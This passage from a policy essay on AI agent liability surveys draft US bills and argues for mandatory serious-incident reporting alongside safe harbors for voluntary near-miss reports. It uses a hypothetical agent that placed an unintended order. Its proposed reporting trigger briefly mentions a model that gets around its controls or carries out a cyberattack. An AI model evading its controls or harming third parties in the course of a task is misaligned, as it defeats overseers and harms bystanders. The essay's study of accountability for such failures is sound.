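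- The draft CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that it would require incident reports, impose civil penalties and let states adopt stronger rules.
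- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold agents' operators, as well as their developers, liable under civil and criminal law for hacking incidents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it.
- The AI LEAD Act would treat a deployer as a developer if it substantially modified an AI system or intentionally misused it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*.
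- A discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains.

Most of these would have little direct effect on the pump maker, because it hacked nobody and used its agent as intended. The duty in the Trump America AI Act comes closest to affecting it, but much would depend on whether "harm" included the shop's financial loss.

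Making developers liable could still affect deployers through contracts. If the developer had to pay the shop for an order that nobody intended, it would want to know what its customer's agent had read and who had approved the order. It could refuse to supply the agent to companies that switched off logging or removed the spending limit. The developer is well placed to do this because it can build the log into the product and learn from thousands of customers. It could not impose these conditions on a company that ran a freely available model on its own computers.

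These proposals might also make developers more secretive. A developer that pays only when a victim can trace the harm to its AI system gains from hiding that link, as in Arlen's model. The SAFE AI Act deals with this better than liability alone would, because it combines liability with a duty to report and puts government evaluators inside the companies.

### A duty for serious incidents and protection for near misses

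The most promising way for lawmakers to combine these routes is to require companies to report serious incidents and to protect those that voluntarily report near misses. The two kinds of report probably need separate systems, because few companies will volunteer their mistakes to an office that may fine them. Wei and Heim found that systems meant both to teach lessons and to hold companies accountable are rare, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs.

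The duty should depend on events that anyone can observe. LawAI recommends such a duty for California, requiring developers to report when a model gets around its controls or carries out a cyberattack, whether or not it causes harm. For deployers, the trigger could be any injury, or a loss of more than $50,000 to somebody outside the company. The fittings order would qualify, and the shop could report it too. LawAI would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and to preserve the evidence for five years, so that they couldn't avoid the duty by not looking for incidents.

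A duty to report near misses is harder to enforce, because nobody outside the company knows about them. LawAI nevertheless proposes that California make developers report them. For the EU, it suggests rewarding companies that report, possibly with an aviation-style safe harbor from sanctions. The reward seems more likely to work for a pump maker whose clerk caught an extra zero in an order before it was sent, because an inspector would have trouble proving that the company had failed to report the error.

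Voluntary reporting can be nearly complete when people have nothing to fear from it. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7 percent of the reports and add details to another 7 percent. But few people would blame a pilot for a bird strike, and the bird leaves marks on the aircraft. Deployers' near misses are more embarrassing and easier to overlook, so suppliers, developers and platforms should be able to report them too.

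A near miss has no victim, but protecting the report could deprive a later victim of evidence. If the pump maker reported a near miss in March and sent the same wrong quantity to the shop in June, the March report would help prove carelessness. The protection should therefore cover fines and the text of the report, but not the underlying log, and it should end if the company doesn't fix the fault.

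#### Are shields redundant once there is a duty?

Critics can object that a shield rewards companies for doing what the law already requires, and for serious incidents they are mostly right. If the pump maker must already report the fittings order, the only benefit of reducing the shop's claim is better compliance, which a larger fine can achieve without hurting the shop.

However, a small fine won't be enough to get companies to report incidents. Suppose reporting an incident raises the damages a company expects to pay from $2 million to $6 million. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million for each violation, so the company would save money by hiding the incident even if it were certain to get caught later. Lawmakers could tie the fine to the size of the harm, or let victims collect extra damages from a company that hid an incident. Victims would then benefit from the rule that gets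 companies to report.

Liability protection can still increase disclosure where a duty is hard to enforce or doesn't apply. It can encourage deployers to report near misses, and perhaps to give fuller accounts than the short, plain descriptions California requires. The SEC's risk-factor rule also suggests that a duty and a safe harbor can support each other, since the rule reached companies that the safe harbor alone had not.

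Timing is another reason to offer some protection. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, about seven months after the 12 months of leniency in the White House's December memo run out. Agencies could extend the leniency until the duty begins without weakening anyone's private claims.

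There is also a political argument for shields. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that California's SB 53 lost liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Lawmakers may again have to give up some liability to get a reporting duty passed. If so, they should offer companies relief from regulators' fines before relief from the claims of people like the machine shop's owners, who aren't part of the negotiations.
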